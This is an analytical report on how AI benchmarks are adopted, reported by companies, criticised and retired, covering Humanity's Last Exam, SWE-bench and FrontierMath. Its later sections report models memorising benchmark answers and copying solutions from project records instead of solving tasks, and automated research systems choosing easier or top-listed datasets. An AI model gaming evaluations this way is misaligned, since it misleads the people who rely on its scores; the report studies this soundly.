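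Even if fame does cause adoption, users who only want scores to compare may choose a famous laboratory's benchmark because they reasonably expect others to use it, rather than because they are imitating anyone's judgement. Expectations about what others will use matter most when a benchmark is new, and all 31 benchmarks in the study were less than two years old when the study period ended.

A better study would have experts rate the questions without knowing who wrote them, then check whether prominence still predicted how often later papers reported a score. Repeating the check after several years would help separate the motives, because prominence should matter less by then if users are following a convention.

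### How a convenient dataset becomes the expected one

Historical work shows more about how researchers choose benchmarks than citation counts do. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins with handwriting recognition in the 1960s, when different laboratories were testing their methods on their own data. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Laboratories, had 50 people write the alphabet and the ten digits, for a total of 1,800 characters. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He wrote that a formal standard should be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine".

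Researchers used the data because they could get it, and tests on it showed that an earlier claim was weak. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method on the shared data, it recognised 19.6%. Bledsoe then tried the method on that data himself, training on the characters of 40 writers and testing on those of the other ten. According to Orr and Kang, this was probably the first documented case of splitting a dataset in this way.

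In their account of more recent practice, which follows earlier research on ImageNet, a team may first pick a dataset because it is convenient or because they like it. If their model succeeds, later teams that want to claim a better result have to use the same dataset, so they have a sound reason to repeat a choice that may have been arbitrary. Frequent use then starts to look like approval by the community, even if few users examined the data. People who build a better dataset often still have to present it alongside the old one, which remains the standard.

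Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that benchmarks also spread because a shared score lets AI researchers keep working without settling their long-standing disagreements about basic approaches. His commentary offers this as a hypothesis and includes no interviews or measurements. He also notes that scores alone can't explain why a field accepted a benchmark in the first place. Researchers may also be drawn to the feedback benchmarks provide. Campolo cites Liberman's recollection that researchers who had objected to their funders' rankings soon began testing every new version of their systems, a habit Liberman compared to gambling.

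Peer reviewers could turn the expected comparison into a requirement by rejecting papers that lack it, but there is little evidence that they do. Koch and colleagues mention the need for record results on established benchmarks as a barrier to new ideas, but their source is a 2018 article in *Wired*. Koch and Peterson claim that leading conferences came to require record scores, but even that would not require a particular benchmark, since an author could set a record on another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people about whether and how benchmarks inform their decisions, but they studied practitioners who apply AI, not people who write or review research papers.

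The reviews would be better evidence, and some conferences publish them. A researcher could count how often reviewers ask for an additional benchmark and what reasons they give. Requests for a score that readers can compare with a rival method's would suggest that researchers choose benchmarks by convention. If reviewers instead asked for a harder test of the method's likely weakness, that would suggest benchmarks are chosen to test claims. Imitation would become much more plausible if reviewers often asked for a famous benchmark that had little to do with the paper's claim.

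### What automated researchers choose

In human research, a benchmark's popularity, quality and authorship are hard to separate. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) removed popularity and authorship as factors by experimenting on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two software systems that use language models to carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper.

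Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a program has to work out the hidden rule that accepts or rejects a string of coloured shapes. They made 20 datasets for it, ranging from very easy to very hard, and gave each a random five-letter name. The systems had to choose four datasets before starting their experiments. They could see only each dataset's name and a supposed best previous score, which Luo and colleagues had set higher for the easier datasets. The datasets appeared in a new random order in every run.

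The systems tended to choose either datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list. A system choosing at random would pick exactly the first four in only one of every 4,845 runs. The order was random, so a preference for the top of the list can't reflect anything about the datasets. The preference for high scores led to easier tests, but it is less clearly a fault, because a system might have treated a high score as a sign of an established benchmark. The systems avoided datasets on which their own methods happened to do well, and Luo and colleagues did not find that the systems chose datasets to flatter those methods.

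Readers would struggle to notice any of this from the finished papers alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model check the systems' work for poor benchmark selection and three other faults. The model was correct 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

The experiment shows that a benchmark can be chosen simply because of its place on a list, even without a famous author or existing scores from real rivals. It doesn't show that people choose this way. A human researcher can ask a colleague about an unfamiliar dataset, and knows that a reviewer may question the choice. But automated systems may eventually affect counts of which benchmarks researchers use. These systems have already produced papers, with varying amounts of human help, that passed peer review at conference workshops and at one main conference.

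### Testing, convention, imitation and convenience

If researchers chose benchmarks mainly to test claims, purpose-built datasets should have displaced those borrowed from other tasks as the field took on more varied problems. Koch and colleagues' figures for computer vision fit this prediction poorly. Their figures for natural language processing fit it better, since researchers there borrowed less. But Koch and colleagues suggest simpler reasons for the lower borrowing, such as larger communities and text datasets that are easier to make.

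Convention explains the concentration well, and also why old datasets survive beside newer ones. But using the same benchmark makes scores comparable only if everyone runs the same test. Chu and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 code collections used an OpenAI software library whose commands had changed in a major update, and that six of these had problems with library versions or mixed commands. One of their two testers rewrote the commands, while the other added code to make the old ones work. If ordinary users' repairs also differ, they may be following the convention for the sake of comparisons that are less exact than they think.

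If researchers choose benchmarks by imitation, prominence should affect adoption even between benchmarks of equal quality. The correlation of 0.71 is consistent with this, but Chu and colleagues could not control for quality. In their survey, 42 safety researchers broadly agreed that authorship is linked to adoption, which suggests that researchers notice the pattern but doesn't explain it.

Researchers also choose benchmarks for convenience, which may matter more than testing, convention or imitation when a benchmark is new. Other laboratories got Highleyman's data for the price of copying and postage, and most of the safety researchers in the survey expected a benchmark to come with code that runs. A benchmark that is easy to obtain and use can gain its first users without being a severe test or having a famous author. Once those users publish scores, others need the same benchmark for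 comparison. If well-known laboratories also release the most usable benchmarks, citation counts will make choices based on convenience look like fashion.

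## Which benchmarks AI companies report

A company announcing a new model already knows the model's scores and can choose which ones to publish. Researchers usually have less freedom, because readers expect them to compare their methods with earlier ones. Company announcements are therefore a good place to look for scores chosen to promote a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blogs now largely define the state of the art for both researchers and the public.

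Baack and colleagues reviewed the model announcements that 11 developers made in 2025. Seven developers were Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They recorded every highlighted benchmark, meaning one named in a model's public announcement. According to the notes for their public dataset, *Benchmarking Cultures 25*, a benchmark counted only if the company gave a score for it in a main table or figure. They found 231 highlighted benchmarks across 139 model releases, 27 of which had none.

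### A small core and a long tail

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Subtraction from the paper's other figures leaves 17 benchmarks that were each used by six or more of the 11 developers. Developers therefore share a small set of tests and also report many that few or no other developers use.

Baack and colleagues scored each benchmark by multiplying the number of developers that highlighted it by the number of releases in which it was highlighted, then taking the square root. This keeps a developer with many releases from dominating the list. A benchmark that two developers highlight in 20 releases scores √40, or 6.3, while one that eight developers highlight in 12 releases scores √96, or 9.8. The ten most popular benchmarks ranked as follows in different groups of developers and models. Anyone can download open-weight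 models, while closed models are available only through the company's services.

| Benchmark | Content | Overall | Western | Chinese | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | School mathematics exam | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
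| AIME 2024 | School mathematics exam | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| MMLU | Questions in many subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

Some benchmarks rank very differently by region. MMMU ranks second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench ranks sixth in the West and first in China. Developers in the two regions may follow different conventions, or the difference may reflect how companies release their models, since the rankings for Chinese developers are similar to those for open-weight models.

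Even the most popular benchmark allows few comparisons between models. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, which is consistent with 44 of 94. Two of those announcements picked at random would both report it only about 22% of the time. For the tenth most frequent benchmark, a translation of MMLU into other languages, the figure is about 6%. Some announcements could not have included AIME 2025 because their models were released before students sat the exam in February 2025.

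This report uses a base of 94 releases because the paper's percentages for individual benchmarks all fit that number, but do not all fit 139. Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as one release in their analysis, which may explain the smaller number.

Baack and colleagues make two other small errors. In their discussion, they call GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, but in their results AIME 2025 comes first, both on the popularity score and by number of releases. They also describe SWE-bench Verified as by far the most adopted benchmark published in 2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2024. The most adopted benchmark published in 2025 is Humanity's Last Exam. Neither error changes the main finding about fragmentation.

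The way they count versions matters more. The dataset has separate entries for GPQA Diamond, GPQA Main and GPQA Science, and for three versions of BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. Separate entries are right for comparing scores, because a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on another. But they also make developers look less alike than they are. If two companies report different versions of GPQA, the dataset records two unrelated choices, even though both companies chose the same source of questions.

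The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether fragmentation is growing. It also leaves out model cards and system cards, the longer technical documents that companies publish with many models.

### One benchmark with several labels

Companies also disagree about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai put it under reasoning in some releases. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba listed it under instructions, "post-training" and "text" at different times.

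Some of these labels may only be table headings. "Text" probably means only that the model received no images. The dataset also leaves the label blank when a company gave none, so some of the remaining 46.3% may be announcements without a label. However, "reasoning" is a claim about an ability, and a company that uses it for a programming test needs more evidence than one that uses "coding". It would have to show, for example, that models with higher LiveCodeBench scores also reason better about problems that involve no code. A company that can change the label between releases also avoids committing to which claim a low score would refute.

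GPQA Diamond's creators wanted questions whose answers non-experts could not easily check, even with the internet, so that researchers could study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Companies now use it as a general measure of scientific knowledge or reasoning. The scores can still be informative, but the benchmark's original design does not justify treating them as a general measure.

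Baack and colleagues examined the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. At least one of them appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. The creators of all five distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. Those who emphasise reasoning often rely on questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Baack and colleagues object that a question about scarce information doesn't necessarily require difficult reasoning. For example, an obscure fact about a hummingbird's bones may be impossible to find online, but someone who knows it can answer without reasoning.

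They also conclude that all five focus heavily on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is true of GPQA Diamond, which consists entirely of science questions, and largely true of Humanity's Last Exam, which is 41% mathematics. It is less convincing for MMLU, where only a third of the questions are on these subjects. The classification is uncertain because only one of the three researchers assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the results. For example, the researchers put GPQA Diamond among the tests of mathematics but list its subjects as only chemistry, physics and biology.

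### Who makes the tests, and who pays

Among the people who created the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. These are shares of authors, so benchmarks with larger teams count for more. If 30 company employees made one benchmark and three academics made another, industry would account for 91% of the authors but only half of the benchmarks.

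Developers had wholly or partly made 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, which is a more direct sign of company influence. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8%) dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all benchmarks in the dataset. Baack and colleagues take this as a rising trend. It may be one, but companies may also prefer to report their newest tests, in which case a count in any year would show the same pattern.

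A company that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, and it knows the answers before anyone else. GraphWalks, for example, tests whether a model can follow connections through a long text, and its source in the dataset is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1. Readers therefore saw the test and the score at the same time, before any rival could try it. But developers sometimes build a test because no existing one measures what their customers need.

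A benchmark has more support when its maker's rivals also report it than when only its maker does. SimpleQA and SWE-bench Verified, which both came from OpenAI, rank among the eight most popular benchmarks across the 11 developers. Google and DeepSeek have no reason to flatter OpenAI's models, so their use of these tests suggests that the companies found the tests useful or that readers had come to expect the scores.

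Funding can create the same conflict of interest when an independent organisation makes the test. Epoch AI built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of the funding only around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material. Epoch AI also held back the solutions to a further set of problems.

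The score may still be accurate despite this arrangement, but relying on it requires the auxiliary assumption that nobody used the problems to improve the model. Outsiders can't check that from the score alone, but the problems held back from OpenAI make a check possible. If a model did much better on problems its developer could see than on equally hard problems held back from the developer, the assumption would be in serious doubt.

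Epoch AI now says its benchmarking is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, with some commissioned work. It lets readers inspect model outputs for most of the tests it runs itself, but for FrontierMath it shows only outputs on ten public problems. Keeping the other problems secret guards against contamination, but readers have to trust the few people who have seen them.

### Did errors in Humanity's Last Exam reduce its use?

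*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of 2,500 difficult questions because leading models already scored over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Its makers intended it as the last broad academic benchmark with fixed answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions directly conflicted with published research.

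Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse audited 321 questions using its own literature-searching AI agent and outside experts. The evidence supported about half of the official answers and contradicted about 30%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

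Ríos connects the errors to the makers' rule that leading models had to get each question wrong. Such a rule can raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes those and leaves 190 sound questions. If the models never give the mistaken official answers, all 50 faulty questions remain too, and their share rises from 5% to 50 out of 240, or about 21%. Filtering with a stronger model would remove more of the sound questions and raise the share further.

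FutureHouse had noticed the errors after testing its own agent on these questions, so it had some interest in finding fault with the answers. A check by the exam's makers partly supports the criticism. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, had revised its paper by September 2025 to include an error rate of 18% for a subset of health-related questions. The discussion also quotes the revised paper as giving a rate of 25% when disagreement between experts is counted differently.

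Baack and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity among developers. More than 60% of the year's announcements mentioning the exam came after FutureHouse's report. If developers had mentioned the exam at a constant daily rate from 24 January 2025, its publication date in the dataset, until the end of the year, about 47% of the mentions would have come after 24 July, the date of Ríos's article. The daily rate of mentions was therefore about 1.7 times as high after the report as before it.

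That is enough to reject the idea that developers abandoned the exam. It is weaker evidence that criticism made no difference, for three reasons.

- The number of mentions is small. Suppose there were 25, and 16 of them came after the report. With constant use, at least that many would come later about 7% of the time by chance.
- Developers may have released more models in the second half of the year. If 60% of all releases after January also came after the report, the exam's share of announcements did not grow at all. The dataset includes release dates, so a researcher could calculate this share directly.
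- A new benchmark usually gains users in its first year. The exam might have spread faster without the report. Other benchmarks of the same age that received no such criticism would give a better comparison than constant use does.

Developers may also have had a reasonable motive for continuing to report the exam. FutureHouse's figure implies about 93 doubtful answers, less than 4% of the 2,500 questions. If the rest were sound, the errors would hardly affect a comparison of two models whose total scores differ by ten points. The errors matter far more when a company cites the exam as evidence of expertise in biology or chemistry, where a perfect expert could apparently score only about 70%.

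FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted as an alternative. This set is not among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, while the full exam ranks ninth. The exam also gained standing after the criticism when the journal *Nature* published it, as University of Sydney (2026) reported in January. The makers had revised their paper by then, so readers may have thought the problem had been dealt with. MMLU remains among the ten most popular benchmarks despite similar reports of wrong answers. But developers sometimes do respond to defects, as OpenAI did when it stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

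### Five companies since 2023

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, which includes the technical documents that Baack and colleagues left out. It covers 267 launch posts, system cards, model cards and technical reports for the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta from January 2023 to October 2026. These documents include 166 benchmarks that at least two of the five companies reported.

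This looks like much more agreement than in the 2025 announcements, where only 85 benchmarks were reported by two or more of 11 developers, but the two counts differ in scope and method. Barres and colleagues covered nearly four years and longer documents, treated versions of a benchmark as one, and excluded exams written for people, public leaderboards and internal tests without a public description. They also counted two companies as sharing a benchmark even if one reported it in 2023 and the other in 2026, by which time a comparison would be useless. Their paper does not give the total number of benchmarks in the documents, so readers cannot calculate what share only one company used.

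Few of the benchmarks that AI companies report claim to test organisational difficulty, which arises when a worker has to get information or permission from other people. This is distinct from technical difficulty. For example, working out when an employee's service began may take only simple arithmetic, but after a merger the relevant facts may be spread among a handbook, a contract and several former colleagues. Only 36 of the 166 company benchmarks (22%) claimed to include any of six organisational features. Suitable tests do exist, since 77% of 523 conference benchmarks about workplaces, interaction with other people or games claimed to include at least one of these features.

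Barres and Barton work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts to write training data and tests. Mercor could profit if developers decided they needed new kinds of benchmark, and the paper includes no statement about this interest. The interest is less likely to have affected the count of 166 than the 22%, which depends on the researchers' definitions and on a language model's reading of each benchmark's paper. When the researchers ran the model again on 40 benchmarks, it gave the same answer on 94% of the claims, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

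### What independent indices include

Barres and colleagues also collected the 106 benchmarks in two public indices (Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index) and 321 benchmark papers that leading conferences had given an award or a prominent presentation. Their overlap figures imply that 58 of the 106 index benchmarks were also among the 166 company benchmarks. Only 13 of the 321 conference papers appeared in either of the other groups.

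Recognition from other researchers therefore seems to do little to get a benchmark into company announcements or indices. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the conference papers all date from 2023 or later, which excludes older favourites such as MMLU. Some of the newer benchmarks may still come into wider use.

Indices and companies use some of the same benchmarks, partly because Epoch AI looks for outside benchmarks that practitioners and researchers refer to widely. A benchmark that several companies report will almost always meet that criterion. Once it is in an index, companies have another reason to report it, because readers can look up competitors' scores. Epoch AI also wants its list to track the best systems, so it added a harder mathematics exam when an earlier set of problems was close to saturation.

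An index can still partly correct for the selection in company announcements. When Epoch AI runs a benchmark itself, it uses documented settings and publishes the results for every model it tests, including models whose developers left that benchmark out of their announcements. This works only for models that outsiders can use. For benchmarks that others run, Epoch AI relies mainly on official leaderboards and trusts their operators to verify the scores.

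### The case for choosing different tests

A developer could reply that companies that make different products should be expected to report different benchmarks. The 2025 dataset covers models that produce text, code, images, audio and video. Its benchmarks include tests of speech translation, image editing and controlling a phone, and a company announcing a chatbot has no reason to report most of these. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks from official OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sources. They found growing use of tests for coding and tool use, but none of the three companies adopted a new test of reading comprehension or common sense after 2023. They similarly suggest that commercial uses may partly explain this choice.

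An announcement is a summary, so a reader who relied on announcements alone would underestimate how much testing a company does. According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 highlighted benchmarks tests safety, but companies usually put safety results in model cards.

Both replies are only partly convincing. Deveci and Ataman found limited overlap in the benchmarks reported even by three companies whose main products compete directly, and the benchmarks also changed between versions of the same company's models. Publishing a disappointing score in a long technical document is better than hiding it, but most customers and journalists will see only the announcement.

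A researcher could test the product explanation by pairing general-purpose models released within a month of each other. If product differences cause the fragmentation, these pairs should share most of their benchmarks. The researcher could then check whether the scores companies reported only in the system card were worse, relative to rivals' scores, than those in the announcement.

### Fragmentation and the four explanations

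Convention explains the widely shared benchmarks well. Most of the announcements included at least one of five familiar general-knowledge tests, and 17 benchmarks were each reported by more than half of the developers. Convention doesn't explain why 146 benchmarks were each reported by only one developer, since a score that no rival reports is useless for comparison. Some of these tests were new and may have gained users since. But 89 benchmarks appeared in only one release, so even the developers that chose them did not report them again that year.

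Companies might produce this long tail by choosing benchmarks that promote their models, but product differences and the habit of trying out new tests would also produce it. The 2025 dataset can't show whether companies highlighted the tests on which they did best, because it records which benchmarks they highlighted and how they labelled them, but not the scores. Independent scores would help to separate these explanations. If a company's models usually rank higher on the benchmarks it highlights than on comparable ones it omits, promotion is the likelier explanation. Selection can also begin before the announcement, for example when a company privately tests several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best result.

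Deveci and Ataman also observed that companies use a benchmark less once their models score highly on it. This is consistent with choosing benchmarks either to promote models or to test them, because a saturated benchmark doesn't impress readers or distinguish the best systems.

The use of Humanity's Last Exam is some evidence against imitation. If developers had adopted the exam only because others had, some should have dropped it after a credible report of errors, but its use did not decline. Developers would have kept it if they needed scores to compare, which fits the convention explanation, or if they wanted a hard test with plenty of room for improvement. The simplest form of the promotion explanation, in which companies overlook defects that raise their scores, fits less well, because wrong official answers usually lower the score of a model that gives the right ones.

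Developers who mainly wanted to test their claims would also use many benchmarks, but they would consistently use each one to test the same claim. The changing labels for LiveCodeBench suggest that some developers don't do this. A company's announcement is also unlikely to contain a severe test, because the company wrote it after seeing the scores.

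## Saturation, and how benchmarks are retired

Deveci and Ataman observed that companies report a benchmark less often once their models score highly on it. By then the benchmark may be saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems and that their scores are near its practical ceiling, the highest score a system could reach without having seen the answers. This ceiling is below 100% if some of the official answers or tests are wrong.

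Ott and colleagues published an early survey of saturation in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the study of the Papers With Code catalogue that also found benchmarks were used very unevenly. Scores often rose until the differences between the best systems were negligible. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues note that this earlier work described the pattern but gave no numerical criterion for it, and propose one.

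### What saturation is not

Suppose experts average 70% on a benchmark and the five best models score 74%, 79%, 83%, 88% and 92%. Every model beats the experts' average, but the models' scores still differ enough to rank them, so the benchmark is not saturated. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no reliable human score.

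The best models may also bunch together at a low score, such as 10% to 12%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. It may mean that all current models share a weakness, that the test is too noisy to tell them apart, or that many of the tasks are faulty. The scores may spread out again when developers build a new kind of model, as happened on some older benchmarks when models began to reason at length or use tools.

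A saturated benchmark does not prove that models have mastered the ability in its title. Models that score 98% on a set of school mathematics problems may have mastered school mathematics, or they may have seen the problems in training. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If the test is valid, saturation is a good sign about the models, and the test has served its purpose.

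### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a benchmark's leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compare the gap between them with its standard error:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of items. The saturation index S is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below 0.01.

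Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, n, where ordinary statistics would use n itself. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with m = n the largest ones would have had tiny standard errors and almost automatically low indices. Akhtar and colleagues also tried m = n and m = 1, which ignores the size of the test.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a benchmark of 400 items.

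| Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label | Benchmarks in the study that keep their default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high | 14 of 60 |
| 20 (default) | 9.5 points | 0.42 | 0.84 | High | 60 of 60 |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 1.89 | 0.03 | Low | 11 of 60 |

The same two scores can therefore count as high or low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, 49 of the 60 benchmarks in the study changed label, though mostly to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation to the default order of 0.92 for the full number and 0.88 for m = 1. Readers can put some trust in a ranking of benchmarks by saturation, but much less in a count of how many are "highly saturated".

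The labels also don't match the usual test of significance well. At the 95% level, the first and fifth models count as indistinguishable if R is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. In the last row of the table, R is 1.89, so the four-point gap is not quite significant even with all 400 items, yet the label is "low". The standard error may also be too large, because the formula treats the two results as independent. Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so a question-by-question comparison would usually be more precise.

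The index also leaves out half of the definition, the requirement that scores be near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Five models with scores from 10% to 12% on 400 items would get an index of 0.96, even though each fails nearly 90% of the test. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can mean stagnation.

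### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues chose their 60 benchmarks mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. They left out benchmarks that involve images or lack an up-to-date leaderboard. Benchmarks that never caught on are largely missing, so the results describe popular tests of language models.

At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Using the full number of items would lower every index, so the count would be at most 29 and probably well below that.

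Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those up to two years old (54.5% versus 42.9%) and had a higher mean saturation index (0.60 versus 0.51). This trend was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that also included size, format, popularity and other properties, age and size had the most consistent association with the index.

Benchmarks with more items had lower indices, but this result is partly built into the measure. The formula includes the number of items, so a larger test gets a lower index even if the gap between the models is the same. The regression therefore does not show that larger tests slow the convergence of scores.

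Much-cited benchmarks also tended to be more saturated, but once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for the benchmarks' age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and no longer significant (p = 0.12). How often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports had almost no correlation with saturation (0.05).

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and the paper's advice relies on this finding more than any other. They conclude that hiding the test data does not seem to prevent saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated and only four were private. If privacy made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that all four private benchmarks were unsaturated. So even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison was not a severe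 test of the claim that privacy is useless, because it would have given a similar result even if privacy had helped a good deal.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks were also less saturated than English-only ones, but this may be because they were on average 16 months younger. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

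Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers repeatedly tune their models to the same fixed target. A simpler possibility is that models have become better at the task, so the best ones all solve nearly everything. Under either explanation, older benchmarks would be more likely to be saturated. A new test set like the one Recht and colleagues made for ImageNet would help distinguish them.

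### OpenAI leaves SWE-bench Verified, and then its replacement

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark, whose tests sometimes rejected correct solutions. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. Other developers widely adopted the new benchmark. But in the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

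OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers judged 82 of the problems (59.4%) to have serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

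If nobody could honestly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models scored less than three points below that. A company could have concluded from a score of 80.9% that a fifth of real software problems were still too hard for AI, when most of the shortfall may have come from the faulty problems.

Models can get past such a ceiling if they have seen the answers. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had memorised, so it is unclear how much contamination raised the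 scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. That check gives little evidence of whether the tasks were sound, and SWE-bench Pro's tasks, like those in SWE-bench Verified, come from the records of software projects.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests, which barely checked the required function. In one task, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and solutions had to reproduce this mistake to pass the tests.

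In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

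A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records instead of solving the tasks. A SWE-bench Pro score could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody could tell which from the percentage.

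OpenAI's conduct fits the testing explanation fairly well, since it published evidence against a benchmark it had made and later against one it had recommended. Its advice that all developers move to a named replacement also fits the convention explanation. Promotion is harder to rule out, because Claude models have tended to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their results elsewhere would predict, which gave OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, a commercial reason to prefer another test. The faults are real whatever the motive, and others have confirmed some of them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it keeps results for 484 of the 500 problems.

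### The correction and saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, began with 50 research-level problems that can take an expert weeks to solve. Epoch AI tests models on the private problems, which originally numbered 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of them (13%). By March 2026 the record was 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

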